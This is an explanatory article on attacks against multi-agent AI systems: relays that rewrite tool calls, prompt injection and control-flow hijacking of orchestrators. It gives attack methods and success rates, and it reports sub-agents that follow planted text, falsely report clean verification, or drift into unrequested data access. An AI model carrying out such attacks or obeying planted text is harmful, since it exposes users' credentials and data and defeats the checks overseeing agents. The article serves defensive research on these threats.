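# Compromised orchestrators in AI agent systems, and checks of an action against declared intent

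## What an orchestrator does and what "declared intent" means

An AI agent system uses a large language model to carry out tasks as well as to write text. The model reads a request and picks operations from a list a developer has supplied, such as querying a database, sending an email or changing a file. It requests each operation with a tool call, a structured request containing a tool name and its arguments, and other software then runs the operation. The orchestrator breaks the user's request into steps and sends instructions to tools and sub-agents. Sub-agents get their tasks from the orchestrator and have no contact with the user.

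Tools and sub-agents usually follow the orchestrator's messages. An attacker who changes a message, or a fault that garbles it, can therefore affect any mailbox or database the system can access. Security researchers have responded with pre-execution checks, which test an action after the system has chosen it but before it takes effect. Many of these checks compare the action with a declared intent, a statement written beforehand of what the action should achieve. How useful the comparison is depends on where the action could have gone wrong and who wrote the statement.

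### The path of one request

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for software that intercepts agents' actions, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "summarize Q3 sales and email the report to the leadership team." The system splits this request into sub-tasks, calls a database tool for the figures and calls an email tool to send the report. Both tools run with credentials that come from the user's identity. The messages behind these two tool calls pass through many more components than the two tools.

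The user's sentence first reaches the orchestrator through a chat window or another application. Someone who has taken over the user's account can change the sentence at this stage, and so can a bug in the application. The user may also unknowingly attach a document that contains a prompt injection, which is text planted in content a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

The orchestrator then sends the model a prompt. Besides the user's sentence, the prompt usually includes the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from memory and the results of earlier steps. Anyone who can write to one of those sources can change what the prompt contains. The prompt may also pass through a relay (also called an API router or gateway), a service that forwards messages between the orchestrator and the model provider. Whoever runs the relay can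 rewrite the prompt in transit.

The model's answer comes back along the same route. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent* documentation, the model emits a function call, the developer's application executes it, and the application returns the output. To send an email, the model only produces a few lines of structured text with the name of an email tool and a recipient, and a relay or the orchestrator's own code can change the recipient before the call is executed.

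Finally, the orchestrator passes the call to a tool or hands part of the job to a sub-agent. In OpenAI's design, a root agent creates sub-agents and assigns each its first task, and the tree below it can grow to any depth. Every agent in the tree has access to the same tools, so a sub-agent that exists only to add up sales figures can also send email if the application offers an email tool. An intruder inside the orchestrator doesn't need to intercept the instruction, because the orchestrator writes it.

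The tool itself can also be malicious. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordering tool that receives a correct order, redirects the goods to an attacker's address and returns a false confirmation. Inspecting the call would reveal nothing wrong. Tool results also go into the model's next prompt, so if the sales database has a free-text comments field, whoever fills it in can write to the model.

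### Intruders, planted text and plain faults

The orchestration layer consists of the orchestrator and the model, prompt templates, memory, control code and message relays it runs on. Errico advises treating this layer as potentially compromised at all times. However, "compromised" covers three different situations, and a check that works in one may be useless in another.

An attacker may have changed the orchestrator's code, a package it depends on, or the relay. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources and sorted 284 distinct attacks by mechanism. They put 51 of them in a class for malicious add-on skills and software supply chains, but warn that such counts reflect what people have written about, not how often the attacks happen. Once the software is compromised, nothing the orchestrator sends is reliable, including its account of what the user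 asked for. Siu and colleagues leave this case out of their threat model, in which attackers work through inputs and never modify code directly.

An orchestrator whose code is intact can still be compromised by reading something false. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) gives an example from OpenCode, a coding agent. The orchestrator called one sub-agent to make a file read-only and a second to verify the work. The first did its job, but the second followed a planted instruction, made a configuration file writable by everyone on the machine, and reported a clean verification. The orchestrator accepted that report without checking the configuration file. A comparison run under another agent program, Pi, ended safely, but no sub-agent followed the planted instruction there, so the run doesn't show whether Pi's orchestrator would have caught a similar false report.

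Some faults involve no attacker. Errico calls one of them intent drift. For example, a user asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent looks up the client's account, searches the client's emails, finds a mention of competitor pricing, searches for data on competitors, and ends up opening confidential strategy documents. Each step has a plausible reason. A detector that scans for planted instructions would miss this drift because no instructions were planted.

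If planted text or drift has compromised the orchestrator, the stored copy of the user's request is probably still intact, so a check can compare actions with it. An intruder may tamper with that copy before anything else.

### The confused deputy

A compromised orchestrator can do damage only because its tools and sub-agents hold real authority. Security engineers call a privileged program that someone tricks into misusing its authority a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* describes events at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had a licence to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the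 write because the compiler had a licence, and the billing information was lost.

Nobody had broken in, and each component followed its rules. Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which to use for a given file. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each both identify a file and grant access to it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the destination file, and an ordinary user would not have had one for the billing file.

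Siu and colleagues define the term more narrowly for agents, as cases where the agent may access a resource and the user may not. An example is an employee without access to the personnel database asking an assistant for everyone's salary. This definition misses cases where the user has permission for an action but never asked for it. If the orchestrator has the sales report mailed to an outsider, the user's account may well have permission to write to outsiders, so comparing permissions finds no violation. Using valid authority for something the user didn't request is closer to Hardy's original complaint.

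David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives one reason to doubt that the sub-agent could notice this. Databases can keep instructions and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far, with no inherent line between instructions and data. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

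His argument concerns outsiders' text that a model mistakes for an instruction. A sub-agent under a compromised orchestrator is in a worse position, because the altered message does come from the orchestrator, whose instructions the sub-agent exists to carry out. A model that separated data from instructions perfectly would still send the report. Ranking instructions by source does not help either. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that gives each instruction an authority level, so that the model can settle conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. But a sub-agent that receives a single instruction, to send the attached report to a certain address, has no conflict to settle.

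The sub-agent has also never seen the user's sentence. If it asked for the sentence, the orchestrator would supply the answer. Errico notes that in delegation generally, the receiving agent cannot see whether the delegating agent is compromised. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, observe that systems typically check entitlements once, at login, and that a compromised or hallucinating agent keeps its privileges afterwards.

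### Whose intent?

If the sub-agent cannot tell, the system needs a separate check that compares the action with a reference. People use "declared intent" for at least three kinds of reference, which different parties produce.

Declared intent can mean the user's request. Errico keeps it in the session's context as the "original request", and Siu and colleagues derive the agent's objective from the user's prompt. The request has the large advantage of coming from the right person, but it is short. "The leadership team" contains no email addresses, so someone has to supply them. Storing the request can also lose detail. Errico's sample record of an action shortens it to "Summarize Q3 sales for leadership", which omits the instruction to email anything. A check that applied this record literally would block the legitimate email.

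Declared intent can also mean the agent's own stated plan. Shi and colleagues define intention as the sequence of plans or actions that the agent generates to reach a goal, though elsewhere in the same survey they use the word for what the agent infers from its inputs before it plans. A plan can name tools and recipients, so comparing an action with it is much easier. But if the model read planted text before it wrote the plan, the plan contains the attacker's step, and the action will match it. Siu and colleagues similarly warn that when a model is asked to state which instructions it is following, someone must verify that its statement is accurate and not a rationalisation after the fact.

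The third is a signed authorisation, a statement that the user, or a service acting for the user, has digitally signed. Anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes to the text. The signature does not establish that the text was right when the user signed it, which is a real gap if the orchestrator drafted it.

The intent record is the stored form of whichever of these a check uses. A claim that an action "matches declared intent" means very little unless we know who wrote the record and who could have edited it since.

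### A trajectory that serves the task, and an action that does

Suppose the record is the user's request and nobody has touched it. There is still the matter of what "matching" means, and Siu and colleagues split it into two properties. Let $p$ be the user's prompt and $o_0 = H_p(p)$ the objective extracted from it. Let $\mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}$ be the trajectory, the sequence of actions and observations up to step $t-1$, and let $a_t$ be the action proposed at step $t$. Then

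$$\text{task alignment:}\quad o_0 \in \mathbf{O} \;\text{ and }\; H_{Tr}(\mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 1$$

$$\text{action alignment:}\quad H_a(a_t, \mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 1$$

Here $\mathbf{O}$ is the set of objectives the agent may pursue. $H_{Tr}$ returns 1 if the trajectory serves the objective and 0 if it does not, and $H_a$ does the same for a single action.

Their running example is a cooking assistant. In one case, the user asks it to find a recipe and order the ingredients, but it starts browsing cookware and adds a skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends one. The trajectory has drifted into shopping the user never authorised, so $H_{Tr} = 0$. In another, the user asks only for recipe suggestions, and the assistant turns on the microphone to pick up talk about ingredients. The trajectory as a whole is still about recipes, so $H_{Tr} = 1$, but $H_a = 0$ for that action.

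At step $t$, the trajectory function covers only what has already happened, so a check that relies on it alone detects a bad email only after it has been sent. Stopping the action beforehand requires $H_a$, but $H_a$ can miss harm that builds up over several steps. In another of the paper's examples, an agent exposes a sensitive file through two actions that each pass on their own: it copies the file into a repository and later opens the repository's permissions to everyone.

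Siu and colleagues call these functions oracles, meaning that they define what a check would need to know, whether or not anyone can compute it. A second language model acting as judge can approximate them, but it may be inconsistent, and it may do worse when an attacker is trying to fool it.

How closely $H_a$ checks a call's arguments matters a great deal, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In one example, a recipe website contains text telling the agent which payment card to use. The paper sets $H_a = 1$ because a purchase with a specified card serves the shopping task, but counts the episode as a violation because an unauthenticated source chose the card. Yet its combined formula allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever $H_a = 1$, so the formula's source test would not flag the card. A judge that checks only whether the kind of action serves the task will likewise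 miss an email recipient chosen by an unauthenticated source.

The framework covers a single agent acting for a single user, and it explicitly leaves open how authorisation passes from one agent to another. This gap is serious for a sub-agent because, if the check computes $o_0$ from the orchestrator's message instead of the user's prompt and that message has been altered, the check judges the resulting action against the altered message.

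### Three alterations of the sales request

The sales request can go wrong in three ways that separate one check from another.

| Case | What the tools receive | What the intent record holds |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | Query for Q3 sales; email of the report to the leadership team | The user's request |
| Changed argument | The same two calls, with an outside address as recipient | The user's request |
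| Added step | The same two calls, plus an export of the customer table | The user's request |
| Changed request | Calls that fit the altered record | A falsified request, for instance to send the report to an outside partner |

If only an argument changes, such as the recipient of an email, the tools and their order are still correct. A check that only compares tools against a permitted list will pass the call, and so will a judge that reads "email the report" but ignores the recipient. Detecting the change requires a trusted list of who is on the leadership team.

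When a step is added, the two original calls are still correct in every detail, and the leadership team gets its report on time. The check has to evaluate the export separately and find that a summary of sales does not need it. This is harder than it looks because sales and customers are related subjects, and a model could produce a plausible reason for the export. Errico's sample record combines an added step with a changed argument. The agent has queried the customer table and now proposes an email headed "Customer Data" to an address at another company.

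If the orchestrator changes the user's request, the check compares the action with a false objective. The action matches that objective, $H_{Tr}$ and $H_a$ both return 1, and the check approves. This can happen even when the check runs in separate software that no intruder has reached. Errico notes that a gateway between agent and tools does not receive the user's original request unless something passes it along. If the orchestrator passes it along, the orchestrator supplies the evidence used to judge its own conduct. To detect the change, a check needs a copy of the request that the orchestrator could not have written, or a signature it could not have forged.

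## Tampering by the software that carries messages

An attacker who runs the relay between the orchestrator and the model provider can alter the calls behind the sales request without breaking into the orchestrator. The attacker doesn't have to defeat any encryption either, because whoever set up the assistant configured it to send every message to the relay.

### Two encrypted connections with plain text in between

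Transport-layer security (TLS), the encryption behind "https" web addresses, protects a connection between two machines. A relay has one such connection to the orchestrator and another to the provider. It decrypts the orchestrator's prompt and encrypts it again to send to the provider, then does the same with the answer on its way back. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the relay therefore has the whole exchange in plain text, including the user's prompt, the tool definitions, the results of earlier tool calls, any credentials in the traffic and the tool calls that come back.

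If the relay changes the recipient of the sales email, the orchestrator still receives a well-formed call to the right tool over a secure connection. It never receives the original, so it has nothing to compare the altered call with.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a response as $r = (x, c)$, where $x$ is the text a person reads and $c$ is the part that software executes, such as a tool name and its arguments. Let $\text{auth}_S(c) = 1$ mean that the model $S$ produced $c$. This always holds on a direct connection, because no intermediary handles the response. Through a relay, the agent executes whatever $c$ it receives without checking $\text{auth}_S(c)$. The user meant only to let the relay read the traffic, but the relay can also control what the agent executes.

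People use relays because one key works for every provider, traffic can move to another model when one fails, access may be cheaper, and some users live where providers restrict direct access. Luo and colleagues looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay. A custom model address made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those 25 accept one or let users supply their own credentials. These 23 applications could send traffic through a relay the user chooses, but the count doesn't show how many users do this.

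Relays can also be chained. *Your Agent Is Mine*, a measurement study by Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), describes a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The reseller gets its keys from an aggregator, the aggregator sends its traffic through OpenRouter, and OpenRouter passes it to the company that hosts the model. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary on the study's full text, the developer configures only the first hop and cannot see the others. One malicious relay is enough to compromise the whole path, and the other relays cannot detect it.

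A relay can alter a call more easily than it can falsify the intent record. If the orchestrator stores the user's sentence on its own machine before it contacts the model, the stored copy never passes through the relay. But if the model drafts the record, the relay can alter the draft on its way back. It can also alter the verdict of any second model reached over the same connection.

### What 428 relays did with the traffic

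For *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 relays from Taobao, Xianyu and shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They registered an account with each relay and connected a coding agent to it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains damage. They gave the agent tasks that produce shell commands, package installations and file changes, then executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent classified the suspicious cases as benign rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

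Nine relays, one paid and eight free, rewrote tool calls to inject malicious code. The researchers also planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service in the traffic, and 17 relays used them. One relay emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet, which held less than $50. All 18 relays that abused planted secrets were free. Only one of the 28 paid relays misbehaved, which is too few to tell whether paying makes a user safer.

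A relay counted as injecting only if it turned a tool call into a command or software dependency under an attacker's control. It counted as misusing a credential only if the researchers could trace later activity on the cloud account to that credential. A relay that copied credentials and kept them for later would not be counted.

Two of the injecting relays hid their tampering. One began only after 50 requests, so a user who tested it with ten would have found nothing wrong. The other altered calls only when the agent was running without human approval and the project was written in Rust or Go. Other relays may have had triggers that the researchers never set off, so the sample contained at least nine injecting relays.

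Most of the sample comes from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates account for most of the free relays, and the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. The rate of about 2% therefore should not be applied to a company's own gateway or to a large commercial service.

Liu and colleagues also studied how relays with honest operators could expose their users. They first leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that relay operators visit. The key was then used for 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4 and exposed more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could not always tell whether the key was being used by a relay operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of relays.

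The researchers then set up decoy relays with known weaknesses or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts. Later, other people's relays began to pass real traffic through them, including about two billion tokens, 99 credentials and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. The researchers could have inserted commands into any of the 440 sessions. In 401 of them, the agent was already executing tool calls without asking anyone, so an altered command would have run. These users had cheap or shared access and may be less careful than most, but they had no way to discover that their traffic was passing through strangers' decoys.

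### From an altered response to an executed action

Finding malicious relays doesn't show that agents obey them. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues built a research relay that could carry out the same attacks and tested it on four public agent programs: OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the four checked whether a response had been altered. Altered commands arrived in a valid form in 100% of cases, and altered package names in 99.6%. The test measured only whether they arrived, and a permission prompt or sandbox could still have blocked the action.

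In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) followed the altered calls through to execution. They recorded ordinary runs of coding agents on three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. They then replayed the recorded responses with one malicious tool call inserted per run, which kept the model's natural variation from affecting the comparison. Each configuration had 1,200 runs, one for each of 400 different malicious calls on each task.

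The relay inserted calls in four ways, from least to most disguised. In the first, it replaced the model's response with a malicious call. In the second, it kept the response and appended a call, as in the sales example, turning $(x, c)$ into $(x, c \,\|\, a)$, where $a$ is the attacker's call. In the third, a model rewrote the visible text to explain the malicious call. In the fourth, the relay generated a new response token by token, mixing the model's next-token probabilities with and without the attacker's instruction, which requires access to those probabilities.

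Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the injected calls at any level. These first runs used modes in which the agents act without asking for permission, but stricter automatic modes did no better. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction is an instruction in the prompt, so it doesn't restrict calls that the relay adds after the model has answered. Some agents also offered an automatic review of risky actions, but the review request travelled through the same relay, so it offered very little protection against tampering there.

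Fu and colleagues did not test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person repeatedly approves actions, so their result of zero does not measure human approval. They also used only three tasks and tried each combination once. But the result was the same across four agents and four levels of disguise, so three more tasks would probably not have changed it.

A user who judges the agent by its finished work would often miss the intrusion. In the crudest attack, the relay replaced a whole response, yet Claude Code's task completion rate fell by only 0.91 percentage points with two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus.

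Luo and colleagues found the same with a subtler attack. The relay alters one executed field and uses the user's own key to have the same model rewrite the surrounding text. On bug fixes for Django, a web framework, the altered code failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of cases while still passing the public tests. On ASB, a general agent benchmark, the attack misdirected the agent on 89.1% of tasks while the user's task was still completed, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection. The gap is unsurprising, since a relay edits the answer after the model has finished and doesn't depend on the model following planted text.

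### Filters and logs on the client's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that users can install without help from the provider or the relay. The first, a fail-closed policy gate, blocks any shell command that downloads or installs something from outside an allowlist of approved internet domains and software packages. The second, anomaly screening, scores each returned call for suspicious features such as risky command patterns. The third, an append-only log, stores each request and response with the relay's address. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports how the defences performed against three kinds of injection.

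| Defence | Altered command | Lookalike package name | Injection behind a trigger | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None, since it blocks nothing |

The gate's perfect score needs careful interpretation because the researchers generated the test cases with their own scripts, and the attacks consisted of exactly the downloads and installations that the gate inspects. A simulated attacker who knew about the gate and kept within its lists got past it in 100% of samples. If a relay changes a package's name to that of a lookalike the attacker has registered with the usual, trusted source, a gate that lists only domains will also let the installation through.

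Lowering the limit on false positives quickly makes anomaly screening less effective. At a limit of 1%, it caught 43.5% of altered commands and almost none of the lookalike packages. The log takes up about 1.26 kilobytes per entry and does not prevent tampering, but after an incident it can help investigators find out which sessions and credentials went through a bad relay.

Fu and colleagues tested a similar allowlist on Claude Code with their more varied set of malicious calls, and it blocked only 30.8% to 44.1% of them. This is lower than Liu and colleagues' 100% because 123 of the 400 calls create or edit files, for instance to introduce a bug, and such a call may involve no domain or package at all. The same fixed list stopped 419 calls when the relay replaced the response and 529 when it appended to it. The paper doesn't explain why a mechanical rule would produce different results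 for the same 1,200 injections, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

Fu and colleagues also had a second model review calls before they ran, and this time the reviewer had its own direct connection to its provider. The reviewers blocked between 39.1% and 64.4% of malicious calls, depending on the model and the disguise. They also blocked legitimate calls, which made up more than half of the calls that Kimi-2.7 Code blocked at the third level of disguise. Calls that edit an existing file, including 49 of the 400 malicious calls, never triggered a review.

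None of these defences can verify that the call received is the one the model produced. They are also built for coding agents, so a list of domains and packages does not protect against a changed recipient in the sales email.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Someone who distrusts other people's relays can run their own with open-source software such as LiteLLM. Fu and colleagues report over 240 million downloads of LiteLLM from Docker Hub, a library of packaged software. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository from which Python developers install packages.

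LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, give the project's timeline in *Security Townhall Updates*. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 soon after. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, and they had been deleted by 16:00. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) nevertheless warned everyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 that they might be affected.

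PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process. LiteLLM was less certain, saying only that it believed the attack was linked to Trivy. It also reported that the attacker had apparently bypassed the normal release process and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, leaving the source code on GitHub untouched.

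The malicious code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys and sent them to a lookalike of LiteLLM's domain. The next day, Schaumann (2026) reported in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, a message to a security mailing list, that the code also installed a backdoor. FutureSearch, which says it was the first to alert PyPI, warned in its security notice, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), that the release could spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of servers that run packaged applications.

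Some victims may have installed LiteLLM without choosing it, because agent frameworks depend on it. Installing one of these frameworks without pinning the version of every component could bring in the malicious release. Users of the official Docker image were not affected because that image pins its versions.

Liu and colleagues treat the LiteLLM incident as large-scale tool-call rewriting, since whoever controls a relay's code can alter every call that passes through it. The attacker could have altered calls, having put code into the file that runs the relay's server, but LiteLLM's notice describes stolen secrets and no altered tool calls. The incident is good evidence that outsiders can get into a relay, but not that they have used one to redirect agents.

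A relay can also expose its owner through an ordinary flaw. In August 2026, LiteLLM published an advisory for one now numbered CVE-2026-84377. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* recounts that any logged-in user could make the relay send its provider keys to a machine the user chose. The relay checked requests against a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete and the check skipped settings nested inside other fields. The advisory does not describe control over other users' workflows. The flaw was one of eleven LiteLLM entries added to a public database of Python vulnerabilities on 1 October. Another entry concerns faulty authentication in the component that forwards traffic to tools. That flaw is closer to the tool calls themselves, but its public record contains little detail and is inconsistent about which versions are affected. The affected ranges recorded for all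 eleven entries exclude versions 1.97.0 and later.

### Putting the relay in an enclave

Xie and colleagues propose keeping the relay but hiding the plain text of messages from its operator. Their system, AEGIS, runs the part of the relay that handles messages inside an enclave, a region that the processor isolates from the rest of the computer. Even an administrator with full control of the operating system cannot read or change what runs there.

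Isolation is of little use to a client who doesn't know what code is inside the enclave. Attestation lets the client check. The hardware platform computes a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the exact software loaded into the enclave, called a measurement, and signs a document containing it. The client can verify the signature and compare the measurement with the expected one. A match identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless, so someone still has to read the source and confirm that it produces that measurement.

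AEGIS puts these pieces together as follows.

1. The operator publishes the relay's source code and signs a statement of its measurement, which goes into a public append-only log.
2. The client, or a coding agent working for the client, reads the source, builds it, and stores the measurement if it matches the published one.
3. At the start of a session, a small program on the client's machine sends the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave returns an attestation containing the measurement, that number and a fingerprint of its encryption certificate.
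4. If everything matches, the client's program sends the request, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. If anything fails, it sends nothing.
5. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to an address on a list built into the measured code, and returns the response unchanged.

The random number stops the operator from replaying an old attestation, and the certificate's fingerprint ties the attestation to this particular connection. Checking the attestation before sending a request also protects the client's secrets. The closest predecessor to Xie and colleagues' system lets the client verify a response only after receiving it, when the relay already has those secrets. Software outside the enclave handles login, billing and the choice of provider account, and it receives labels and token counts but no message contents.

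The central guarantee is what the paper calls faithful relay. Let $b$ be the request the client submits and $b'$ the one the provider receives. Let $r$ be the response the provider returns and $r'$ the one the client accepts. Then

$$\Pr\big[\, b' \neq b \;\lor\; r' \neq r \,\big] \le \mathsf{negl}(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is a security parameter, such as the length of a key, and $\mathsf{negl}(\lambda)$ is a probability that becomes vanishingly small as $\lambda$ grows. The operator can still make a request fail, but cannot get the client to accept an altered response as a successful one.

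The proof assumes that the enclave runs its program correctly, that both encrypted channels are secure, and that the program copies every byte unchanged. The paper does not prove the last assumption, which has to be checked by reading and testing the code, so the authors kept the code short. The trusted relay has 851 lines in five files. On a broader count, it has 1,236 lines, while the nearest open-source alternative has 10,434 on the same count.

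Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the code to test whether ordinary users could audit it. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. They treat this as a pilot. A dishonest operator would have more reason to hide a fault well than the researchers did.

All the relay attacks that Liu and colleagues had catalogued, including silent copying of secrets, worked against an ordinary relay and failed against AEGIS. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. About 2 of those came from the enclave, since the same code outside one added 3.7. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte one. Model calls in the tests took about a second, so few users would notice the delay on a request as small as the sales one.

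The operator still learns the size and timing of messages. This leak is serious because researchers have previously reconstructed text from the sizes of encrypted pieces in a streamed response, and a relay operator is well placed to do the same. Xie and colleagues also do not address physical attacks on the enclave or attacks that infer its contents from the processor's behaviour.

The protection also ends at the service that receives the request from the enclave. One of the three services tested, OpenRouter, is itself a relay and receives plain text, so AEGIS does not protect the message beyond it. Xie and colleagues describe how one attested relay could require attestation from the next, but leave this to future work.

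The other difficulty is adoption, because a marketplace seller who injects code into tool calls will not install AEGIS. The design helps clients willing to refuse any relay that cannot attest, and an organisation could make that refusal a rule.

### Signatures from the provider

The provider could instead sign each response, so that the client can detect any change, no matter who runs the relay. Liu and colleagues ask for a signature covering the model's name, the tool's name, its arguments, the reason the response ended and a random number from the client. They compare it to the signatures that let a mail server verify which domain an email came from. As of April 2026, they knew of no major provider that offered such signatures for tool calls.

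Luo and colleagues built a working version called sign-c. Honest relays often reformat messages, so a signature over the whole response would fail on legitimate traffic. Sign-c therefore signs only the fields that the agent will execute, after converting them to a standard form that survives reformatting. A relay might also delete the signature, so a small program on the client's machine records which routes should carry signatures and treats a missing one as a failure. The same program signs outgoing requests so that the relay cannot alter the prompt either.

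They tested it on new-api, a widely used open-source relay, where it rejected every tampered response and no honest ones. It increased the model's response time by 0.0167%, or about 0.17 milliseconds for a one-second response.

Signing has an advantage over an enclave when a message passes through several relays. The client can verify the provider's signature however many relays handled the message, without their cooperation. Signing does need the providers' cooperation, which users cannot secure, while AEGIS works with providers as they are now. AEGIS also hides the message from the relay's operator, whereas a signature alone does not stop anyone from copying a password in transit. To prevent that, Sign-c has an optional encryption layer that hides the message body but leaves the routing information readable.

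Xie and colleagues list provider signatures as protecting responses only. This is true of the proposal from Liu and colleagues, but sign-c covers both directions. Xie and colleagues make a stronger point about streaming. Some agents begin to act on a response before it is complete, so a signature that arrives at the end is too late for them. AEGIS protects each piece as it arrives, while signatures require the agent to wait for the complete call.

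Both schemes check calls on the client's side of the relay, before the orchestrator acts. An intruder in the orchestrator's code can therefore change an email's recipient after the call passes the check. To catch the change, the email tool would have to verify the provider's signature itself, and neither scheme requires this.

Neither scheme deals with a model that proposes a harmful call itself, a case that Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude. Suppose someone has planted text in the comments field of the sales database, and the model reads it and addresses the report to an outsider. The provider's signature is valid because the model did produce that call. The enclave passes the call on unchanged, the client's verification succeeds, and the email tool sends the report.

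## Taking over an orchestrator through the content it reads

An attacker who controls no relay and none of the orchestrator's software can still influence the orchestrator by writing something that one of its sub-agents will read, such as an entry in the comments field of the sales database. Sub-agents may also read web pages, email attachments and shared documents, which an attacker can often write to without any access to the system.

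### How a report becomes an instruction

Planted text can tell the agent that reads it to do something harmful, but this often fails because the agent may recognise the instruction or have no tool for carrying it out. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a less direct attack. The paper calls it control-flow hijacking because it changes which agents run and in what order.

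1. A user asks the system to summarise a web page or open a file.
2. The orchestrator gives the job to a sub-agent that can read pages and files but do little else.
3. The page contains text that resembles an error message, and the sub-agent reports it accurately.
4. The orchestrator takes the report as news about the task and decides that a more powerful agent, such as one that runs code, has to help.
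5. The more powerful agent receives an ordinary instruction from the orchestrator and carries it out.

Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, such as the contents of a page, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator needs metadata to recover from real errors, such as a locked file. But both arrive as text from the same sub-agent, so whoever writes the page can make its contents look like metadata.

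They write $A_i^{\alpha}$ for agent $i$ taking action $\alpha$, and $\text{Out}(A_i^{\alpha})$ for what the action returns. If $d'$ is the planted document, a hijacked run has the form

$$A_1^{\alpha} \to \dots \to A_n^{\sigma(d')} \xrightarrow{\;\text{Out}(A_n^{\sigma(d')})\;} \text{attack trace}$$

The steps up to the reading of $d'$ serve the user's request, and the attacker has chosen all the steps after it. Only the output of the agent that read $d'$ connects the two sets of steps.

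In the sales system, text in the comments field could lead the database agent to report a problem with the figures, and the orchestrator might respond by adding a step that exports the customer table.

### Success rates in three frameworks

Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but CrewAI worked only with the two OpenAI models. In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a web page, which led it to a file of code that would give the attacker control of the computer. In a second test, the malicious file was already on the user's machine. An attack counted as successful if the system tried to run the code. When it did, a modified code-running agent recorded the attempt and stopped.

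With GPT-4o, the results were as follows. Each web-page figure comes from 60 attempts.

| Orchestrator | Web page | Local file |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 97% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 68% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 95% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 87% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 8% |

No orchestrator was consistently the safest. MetaGPT was the most vulnerable when the attack came through the web page and the least vulnerable when it came through the local file. Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order, so an attacker has no central agent to sway. Its agents can still see part of one another's history, which was enough for the attack to work.

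Across all four models, web-page results ranged from 2% to 100%. The paper reports averages of 45% to 64% per orchestrator, but some of these don't match its own figures. For example, it gives an average of 58% for Round-Robin, but the four results average 76.5%. The results for individual models are therefore safer to use.

Stealing data was harder than running code, probably because it took more steps. On CrewAI with GPT-4o in every role, a web page got the system to send out personal data in 27% of attempts and to run the attacker's code in 62%.

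### Why cautious agents are not enough

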